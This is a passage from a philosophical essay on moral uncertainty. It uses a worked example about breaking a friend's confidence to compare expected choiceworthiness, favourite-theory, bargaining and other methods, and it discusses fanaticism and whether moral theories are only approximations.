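Kaj Sotala has a more modest view of what moral theories can do. In *Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)* (2014), he argues that any formal ethical system is a crude attempt to put our intuitions and desires into words. He used to spend a lot of time wondering which kind of utilitarianism was correct, but came to think this had done him more harm than good, because people can't observe most of what goes on in their own minds. He compares the finer points of formal ethics to calculating a sixth digit when the instruments measure only three. By this analogy, Ross's comparison of 1,000 with 1,001 would already be too precise, since it requires four digits.

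Sotala says that he leans towards utilitarianism, meaning that it conflicts less often than other theories with what he already wants to do. He also found that asking what utilitarianism required of him made him feel obligated but gave him little desire to act, and he had recently come close to burnout. This second argument is about decision procedures, and a utilitarian can accept it. As one reader commented, Mill and Sidgwick also recognised that people's motives don't follow utilitarian calculations.

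The first argument has larger consequences. If Sotala is right, "keep promises" approximates what a particular person feels and wants, and a better principle would conflict with those feelings and desires less often. Ruth's and Owen's principles may then both be accurate, and they don't contradict each other, because they describe different people.

Owen and Ruth may still be in conflict. If they run a charity together and have to choose between A and B, only one of them can get their way. Expressivists, who think moral statements mainly express feelings, commands or plans instead of describing facts, can treat this conflict as moral disagreement. So Owen and Ruth may have plenty to argue about even if there is no moral truth.

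But without such a truth, it is hard to say that either of them has confused a rule of thumb with an ideal standard. A rule can fail only if there is a correct answer that it misses. Suppose Ruth knows every fact in Ross's example and still feels that A should get the 1,000 units. If her principle only summarises her feelings, it has succeeded. Owen can't tell her that she is applying a useful rule where it no longer serves its purpose, unless he means a purpose of hers.

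Another reader of Sotala's essay noticed a similar difficulty. He might feel one day that stealing a candy bar is wrong, and the next day that denying him one is wrong. A consistent moral theory might imply that one of these feelings is mistaken. But if the theory is only supposed to describe his feelings, it is hard to see how either could be mistaken.

One solution is to ask what people would want if they knew all the facts and thought clearly. Herman's test for moral errors works in much this way, and Sotala asks himself which of his present desires he would like to cultivate. This gives each person a standard that their present feelings might not meet, but it doesn't give everyone the same standard, because Ruth might still favour A after perfect reflection while Owen favoured B. They would also have to agree on what clear thinking involves, since defining it as giving equal weight to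 everyone's welfare would decide the dispute for Owen in advance, and defining it as honouring one's commitments would decide it for Ruth.

Ross also began with what people think on reflection, but he reached a very different conclusion. He regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of science. He thought some convictions may be illusions, and that we should reject them when they conflict with others that survive reflection better. He could call them illusions because he thought our convictions are about something beyond themselves. But he admitted that we can learn about right and wrong only by thinking. Owen and Ruth would therefore have much the same evidence whether Ross or Sotala was right, so they can't use it alone to find out whether there is a truth to discover.

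### Whether A has a complaint

In practice, Owen and Ruth can give the same advice. Nobody can tell 1,000 units of good from 1,001, and people who break promises for small gains will often misjudge the gains. Both would also miss an appointment to save a life.

Suppose instead that the figures are certain, the man who made the promise is about to die, and A will never find out whether he kept it. Owen thinks the dying man should help B and has nothing to apologise for. Ruth thinks A has a claim on him that one extra unit for someone else can't outweigh. Adding exceptions to "keep promises" won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the exceptions are. Realists will say that at least one of them is mistaken about what the dying man should do. If Sotala is right, both may have described their own attitudes perfectly and still want him to do different things.

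## A breach of confidence decided under moral uncertainty

Owen and Ruth have settled views, but many people are less sure of theirs and still have to act. Suppose Nina promises to keep a secret for her friend Tom, and he tells her that he has started gambling again. A week later, his sister Clare tells Nina that she is about to lend him her savings for a new business. Nina can warn Clare or say nothing. She thinks utilitarianism is probably right, but she takes deontology seriously.

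Nina's doubt is a case of moral uncertainty because it would remain even if she knew every other fact. She may respect the rule "keep confidences" because she believes it states what makes acts right, or because she trusts it as a good guide to which acts are right. What she should do depends partly on which reason she has.

### Multiplying credence by stakes

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends the best-known method for such decisions, which is maximising expected choiceworthiness. Nina gives each theory a credence from 0 to 1, according to how strongly she believes it. For each theory, she then gives every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strongly the theory favours that option. She multiplies each choiceworthiness by her credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

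Suppose her credence is 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in deontology. Keeping the secret is worth 0 on both theories. Telling Clare is worth +10 on utilitarianism, because it saves Clare money, and -30 on deontology, because it betrays Tom.

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-30) = 7 - 9 = -2

Nina should therefore keep the secret, although she thinks utilitarianism is more than twice as likely to be true. She should tell Clare only if her credence in utilitarianism is above 75%.

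The main argument for this method is that people already treat doubts about facts in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death -100, drug A is worth 90 and B and C each average 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain that another drug would be better.

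MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can assign probabilities to moral theories, as we do to a drug's effects, even though moral theories are either necessarily true or necessarily false. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of pi is 7. That digit couldn't have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

Nina may have an option like drug A. She could urge Clare not to lend Tom money without saying why. If this hint is worth +9 on utilitarianism and -5 on deontology, its total is 6.3 - 1.5 = +4.8, which beats both telling and silence, though it is not the best option on either theory. For now, we can assume that Clare would guess the secret at once, so hinting is the same as telling.

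### What happens when Nina sorts her reasons

Nina now asks why she gives deontology any credence. She imagines that Clare is certain to keep her savings, Tom never finds out, and nobody trusts anyone less. Most of her objection to telling disappears. She concludes that two-thirds of her credence in deontology was really trust in the rule as a guide to good results. A utilitarian can trust the rule for that reason too, so Nina moves 0.2 of her credence to utilitarianism.

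0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-30) = 9 - 3 = +6

Distinguishing the rule of thumb from the ideal standard now seems to have reversed her decision. But Nina has left out her reason for trusting the rule, which is that people who break confidences for good reasons often do harm they didn't foresee. Tom might find out, stop confiding in anyone, and gamble more. If she no longer counts this belief as support for deontology, she has to count it as a reason to doubt the +10.

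Suppose telling Clare has a 40% chance of backfiring, with a result worth -15. Telling is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-15) = 0 on utilitarianism. The total is 0.9 × 0 - 3 = -3, so Nina should keep the secret after all.

She could also make the opposite mistake by lowering her forecast to 0 and leaving her credence in deontology at 0.3. The total would then be -9, because she would have counted the same doubt twice.

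| Where Nina counts her trust in the rule | Credence in utilitarianism | Value of telling on utilitarianism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As credence in deontology | 0.7 | +10 | -2 |
| Nowhere | 0.9 | +10 | +6 |
| As doubt about the consequences | 0.9 | 0 | -3 |
| In both places | 0.7 | 0 | -9 |

Nina's original sum is nearly right, but only by luck. Counting her trust as credence in deontology lowers the total by 8, while counting it as doubt about the consequences lowers it by 9. If telling had a 20% chance of backfiring, it would be worth +5 under utilitarianism, and the correct total would be 4.5 - 3 = +1.5, so she should tell. Her original sum would give -2, and counting her trust both ways would give -5.5.

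Sorting her reasons also shows Nina what to find out. If she learns that Tom has been hoping someone would tell Clare for him, she should lower her estimate that telling will backfire. But if she treats her trust in the rule as credence in deontology, the news won't change that credence.

### Counting each doubt once

Nina can avoid double counting by making a table of every combination of theory and outcome and giving each one a single probability. In this table, the betrayal has a 40% chance of backfiring whichever theory is true, and it scores -30 under deontology however it turns out.

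| | Telling helps | Telling backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism is true | 54% chance of +10 | 36% chance of -15 |
| Deontology is true | 6% chance of -30 | 4% chance of -30 |

The four products are 5.4, -5.4, -1.8 and -1.2, which add up to -3. To use the table, Nina has to say whether a given worry is a reason to change the rows or the columns.

Some moral and factual doubts are linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong result. Robinson's *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* discusses a puzzle by Abelard Podgorski in which an angel gives Heloise a box. The angel knows what is good, never lies, and says that opening the box will do good. Heloise can tell from a squeal inside that it holds either an azzip or a buzzip. She is evenly split between a theory on which releasing an azzip is worth +1 and a buzzip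 -2, and another on which the values are reversed. If she gave each of the four combinations a 25% chance, opening the box would be worth -0.5. But the angel's word rules out both bad combinations, so opening it is worth +1.

Nina would face a similar problem if a wise friend who knew the whole story told her that warning Clare was right. This would be evidence about her moral theory and her forecast together. If she became more confident in both as though she had heard two separate pieces of advice, she would count the friend's opinion twice.

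Robinson uses the puzzle to examine the view that only doubt about facts affects what a person ought to do. Some who hold this view think people are to blame for moral ignorance but not for factual ignorance. Others think it is a kind of fetish to aim at "whatever is right" instead of caring about Tom and Clare. Sorting Nina's reasons matters even more if only factual doubt is relevant. If utilitarianism is true, her credence in deontology doesn't affect what she ought to do, but a 41% chance that telling will backfire is enough to make it wrong.

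MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Sophie, who isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding what to eat. The argument is convincing in her case because the same wrong is at stake either way. Nina's two doubts concern different amounts, -30 for betraying Tom and -15 for a warning that backfires, so she has to separate them even if moral and factual doubt count equally.

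She may not separate them accurately. Shou and colleagues found that people seldom fully believe what an example stipulates, so some of the objection that survived her test may still be caution. Her belief in utilitarianism may need the same sorting, because re-examining only the theory she likes less will bias the result. Ross thought that doing the most good is right when no promise or other special duty is involved. If half of Nina's original 0.7 credence in utilitarianism was only trust in "do the most good" as a guide to such cases, her credence in deontology should be 0.65, and the first sum becomes 3.5 - 19.5 = -16.

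### What the -30 is measured in

Nina's sum also works only if both theories use the same units. If betraying Tom were worth -20 instead of -30, the original total would be 7 - 6 = +1, and she should tell.

One way to compare theories is to find something they agree on. Both might value saving Clare's money at +10, with deontology adding -40 for the betrayal, which gives the -30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works best for theories with overlapping values. It helps much less with Kantianism, which classifies acts as permitted or forbidden and doesn't rate murder as ten times as wrong as lying.

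Another proposal is to rescale the theories so that each one's values have the same spread over all possible options, which is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the spread depends on how much weight each one gets. Nobody has found an obviously fair way to assign those weights. Some philosophers conclude that no comparison between such theories makes sense, which would make Nina's sum meaningless.

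### Credence in an approximation

So far, Nina's 0.7 has been her probability that utilitarianism is true. But suppose every theory she knows is an approximation, as Kulveit says of deontology and virtue ethics and others say of ethical models in general. Then none of them is exactly true, and she should give each a credence of about zero, as a physicist would give to the claim that Newton's laws are exactly true, so her 0.7 would have to mean something else.

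It might be her credence that the exact truth, which nobody has formulated yet, belongs to the utilitarian family. Grouping theories this way has some advantages. MacAskill and colleagues describe Tracy, who has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. It would be absurd for Tracy to follow utilitarianism just because it is the single theory she finds most credible.

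But Nina also needs to know what the unformulated theory implies about telling Clare. If she splits her 0.7 equally between versions that value telling at +10 and versions that give more weight to trust and value it at +2, the average is +6 and the first sum falls to 4.2 - 9 = -4.8. These versions are her own guesses, and the true theory may not belong to any family she has heard of.

Jennifer Carr suggested another approach in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020), assigning credences to claims about the value of the options themselves. Suppose Nina is 60% sure that breaking her word matters only for its effects, 30% sure that it counts for 10 against telling, and 10% sure that it counts for 40. On average, it counts for 3 + 4 = 7 against telling. If telling is certain to bring Clare +10, the total is 10 - 7 = +3. If there is a 20% chance of backfiring, the expected benefit is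 only 5, and the total is 5 - 7 = -2. These claims are about one act, so one of them could be exactly true even if every general theory is an approximation.

In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) replies that avoiding theories doesn't by itself justify comparing the numbers. He imagines a man who can't decide whether to eat fish because he trusts both Ross and Peter Singer. Even if the man had a formula from each philosopher for valuing the options, he wouldn't know how many of Ross's units were worth one of Singer's.

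A woman in another of Aboodi's examples has conflicting feelings of her own about eating fish. She can measure the options in the same unit on both views, based on how much she would mind going without the fish. Avoiding it is worth -1 on either view. Eating it is worth +1 if animal suffering hardly matters and -6 if it matters as much as human suffering. She is evenly split between the two views, so eating it averages -2.5, which is less than the -1 for avoiding it, and she should avoid it.

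Nina can compare her numbers if they express her own mixed feelings about Tom, but not if she got one from Mill and another from Kant. Carr's approach seems the most promising for a decision like hers, since it doesn't require her to know the content of an unwritten theory. It helps her less in treating similar cases alike, because her beliefs about this secret may not help much with the next one. It still assumes that moral certainty comes in degrees that behave like probabilities. According to *Moral Bayesianism*, many philosophers make this assumption, often without stating it.

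### Choosing a theory by scale or purpose

Physicists use whichever of Newton's and Einstein's theories is accurate enough for the problem, rather than giving each a credence and averaging the answers. Nina might likewise do without credences, using deontology for a secret between friends and leaving consequentialism to a health ministry writing rules for millions of patient records.

But physicists can calculate the error they are accepting. At 1% of the speed of light, a moving clock runs slow by only about 0.005%, so Newton's theory is good enough for most purposes. Ethics has no formula for the error in a rule of thumb. Suppose Tom is an accountant who has been gambling with his clients' savings. If Nina should keep his secret when he has one client but weigh the consequences when he has ten thousand, there must be some number at which she should change methods. A consequentialist would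 put it where keeping confidences stops doing good on the whole, and a threshold deontologist where the harm becomes great enough to override Tom's claim on her. To choose a method by the number of clients, Nina therefore still has to choose between the two theories.

Nina could instead treat 0.7 and 0.3 as measures of how useful each theory is for her purpose. Weather forecasters do something similar when they combine several models, none exactly true, and give more weight to those that have predicted better. Nina has no such record for her theories, because she can't check moral verdicts the way forecasters check predictions against the weather.

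These weights also weaken the argument for expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral doubt like a bet. If 0.7 measures usefulness, it isn't a 70% chance that telling Clare is really worth +10. Nina needs some other reason to multiply the weights by the values, perhaps that the result is a fair compromise between two useful ways of thinking.

### Favourite theories, parliaments and markets

Nina could skip the multiplication and follow whichever theory she believes most. Under this method, called My Favourite Theory, she should warn Clare in the original case, where her credences are 0.7 and 0.3. She should still warn Clare if the betrayal were worth -30,000.

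The verdict also depends on how Nina counts theories. Suppose she learns of three versions of utilitarianism and splits her 0.7 credence among them as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Deontology, at 0.3, becomes her favourite theory, so she must keep the secret, although all three versions of utilitarianism recommend the same act. If every theory is an approximation with many possible refinements, the method may pick whichever theory philosophers have refined least. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the method with Olle Torpman, gave it up in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the method can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory the person finds credible, than another available series.

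To give every theory some influence, Nina imagines a moral parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to her credence in it. But utilitarians would hold 70 of the 100 seats and win every majority vote, so the other members would need some way to bargain.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) replace the parliament with a market. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals that benefit everyone involved. Where several deals are possible, the Nash bargaining solution determines which one they make.

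Kaczmarek and colleagues designed the theory partly for decisions about charitable giving. Jane has a 60% credence in a moral theory on which deworming children does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and a 40% credence in one on which soup kitchens do five times as much. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she gives everything to deworming. In the market, she gives 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, which they think many people would find more reasonable.

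Nina can't tell 70% of a secret, so if the representatives make no deal, a lottery picks which of them decides, and each one's chance equals its share. This gives a 70% chance of telling, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = +7 to the utilitarian and 0.7 × (-30) = -21 to the deontologist. If hinting is possible after all, and is worth +9 to the utilitarian and -5 to the deontologist, both prefer it to the lottery, so Nina should hint.

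When Nina can only tell or keep quiet, the representatives have nothing to trade. Under one version of the theory, she should then draw lots. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this kind of result, which one of them finds plausible and another "wildly unattractive". Under the other version, she should choose the most likely outcome of the lottery, which is telling Clare. This again ignores how serious the betrayal is according to deontology.

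The representatives can do better if they bargain over several decisions at once. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If the representatives bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction. If they bargain over each choice separately, they reach no deal, and the method may allow any combination.

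Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any rule for which choices to combine is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person should combine all the choices she can make now. This limit is sensible, but it means what Nina should do about Tom's secret can depend on whether she happens to be choosing a charity that afternoon.

Bargaining suits approximations better than betting does, since a theory can deserve seats without being exactly true. But Nina still has to explain why utilitarianism gets 70 of them. She may also be unsure which method to use, and then unsure how to handle that doubt. Brian Weatherson thinks this regress defeats all such methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Philip Trammell that, under fairly strong assumptions, the methods converge at higher levels of doubt.

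### When a tiny credence decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness lets high stakes outweigh low credence. This is its main advantage over My Favourite Theory, but it also means that a theory Nina hardly believes can determine her decision. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Suppose Nina is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives a 1% credence to a strict theory on which breaking a confidence is worth -10,000. The expected choiceworthiness of breaking the confidence is then 9.9 - 100 = -90.1. Even if Clare had ten times as much to lose, it would still be negative, at 99 - 100 = -1.

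The problem is worse when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain that he should lie, but gives a tiny credence to a theory on which lying is always wrong. If that theory makes the lie infinitely bad, any credence above zero is enough to rule out lying. But Doug should presumably also give some credence to the view that failing to save the ten is infinitely bad, and then the calculation gives no answer.

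Doug could avoid this problem by giving strict theories no credence. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be unreasonable, because he would have to be certain that no evidence could change his mind. But if everyone whose judgement he respected came to accept a strict theory after long reflection, he ought to take it more seriously.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formally defines fanaticism and proves that expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a method can be under that definition. Its example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in one room, and there is a 50% chance that the four people who live in the other are inside.

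| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to save the four | -1 | -10,000 | -100.99 |
| Save the one | -2 | -1,000 | -11.98 |

The robot saves the one person, although it has a 99% credence in a theory that recommends trying to save the four. Szabo and colleagues propose using the median rating, weighted by credence, instead of the average, and prove that this is never fanatical. But with only two theories, the median is the rating given by whichever theory has more than half the credence. If Nina were 51% sure of utilitarianism, she would ignore a 49% chance of doing something terrible. They also propose a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. This discards less information, but someone has to decide how much to trim.

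Ignoring small probabilities has a similar problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that small risks accumulate. Someone who takes a thousand independent one-in-a-thousand risks has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This objection is stronger when the doubt is about facts than when it is about moral theories. Nina's strict theory is either true in every case or false in every case, so her chance of having done something terrible stays at 1% however many secrets she tells.

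Philosophers have also suggested capping how much anything can matter, but then saving one person's life might count for less because somebody had already saved others. Bargaining avoids fanaticism without such a cap. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten doesn't change the Nash solution, because the solution never compares one theory's units with another's. The drawback is that a theory doesn't gain influence over a decision even when the stakes really are enormous, unless it has something to trade.

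Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, traces the problem to expected value theory, which recommends the same kind of calculation for uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues therefore expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, though they think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

They also point out that the result depends on how Doug compares the theories. If a life has the same value on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad. If a lie is equally bad on both, the ten lives count for far more than the lie on utilitarianism, and Doug should lie. They find the first comparison more natural, but a very small credence in the second is enough to change the verdict. Doug then gets the answer most people want, but only because one small credence outweighs another.

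### Does a limited range solve the problem?

Treating moral theories as approximations may seem to give a better answer. Physicists don't trust Newton's laws near a black hole, and Roussos's ecologist doesn't believe the equation when it predicts an empty pond. Likewise, if "never lie" is an approximation suited to ordinary life, its infinite penalty in Doug's case could be an artefact of the approximation, and he could ignore it.

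This is a good reply to some large numbers. Suppose Nina arrived at -30 by thinking about ordinary secrets between friends. If she multiplies that figure by a thousand for a secret that seems a thousand times as important, she is using it far outside the range of cases it came from. That gives her a reason to distrust the result other than disliking it.

But if the strict theory is unreliable in Doug's case, he doesn't know how bad the lie is, and it may still be very bad. An engineer whose model of a bridge is unreliable in hurricane winds doesn't conclude that hurricanes are harmless. To ignore the penalty, Doug needs a separate reason to think that the true penalty is smaller than the theory's approximation of it.

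The reply also assumes that the strict theory is only an approximation, which Kant would have denied. Suppose Nina is 99% sure that he was wrong about this. She then gives one hundredth of her 1% credence in the strict theory, or 0.0001, to the view that it is exact. If the betrayal has a value of -1,000,000 on that view, it contributes 0.0001 × (-1,000,000) = -100, which outweighs Clare's +10. An infinite penalty would outweigh any benefit, however sure Nina was that the theory was only approximate.

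So a theory's limited range justifies a remedy only where there is independent evidence of the limit. If Doug decides that the strict theory doesn't apply to him because its verdict seems absurd, he has assumed the remedy. His decision may still be reasonable, since an absurd verdict is some evidence against a theory, but he could have made the same case without mentioning approximations. Anyone who uses the argument from limited range against strict rules should also be willing to use it against utilitarian claims about astronomical numbers of future people.

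### Whether to tell Clare

Nina's friends might object that nobody should betray a confidence because of a sum with invented numbers. They could be rejecting expected choiceworthiness, or they could be giving advice that its defenders can accept. After she has sorted her reasons, the total turns negative if the chance of backfiring exceeds about 27%, and Nina can't tell 25% from 30%. She might come closer to the ideal calculation by following a simple rule, such as keeping confidences unless someone faces serious harm, and thinking hard about what counts as serious. The distinction between criteria and decision procedures therefore applies to methods for handling moral doubt as well as to moral theories.

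Suppose it is certain that telling Clare will save her money, that Tom will never learn who told her, and that Nina will be no readier to break the next confidence. Nina's trust in the rule as a guide then no longer gives her a reason to keep quiet. Owen would tell her to warn Clare, but Ruth might say that Tom is still entitled to Nina's silence. Nina should tell Clare if her remaining credence in deontology is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3, and expected choiceworthiness doesn't determine which credence she should have. If she tells, she, Owen and Ruth may also disagree about whether she should regret a wrong that she probably didn't commit.
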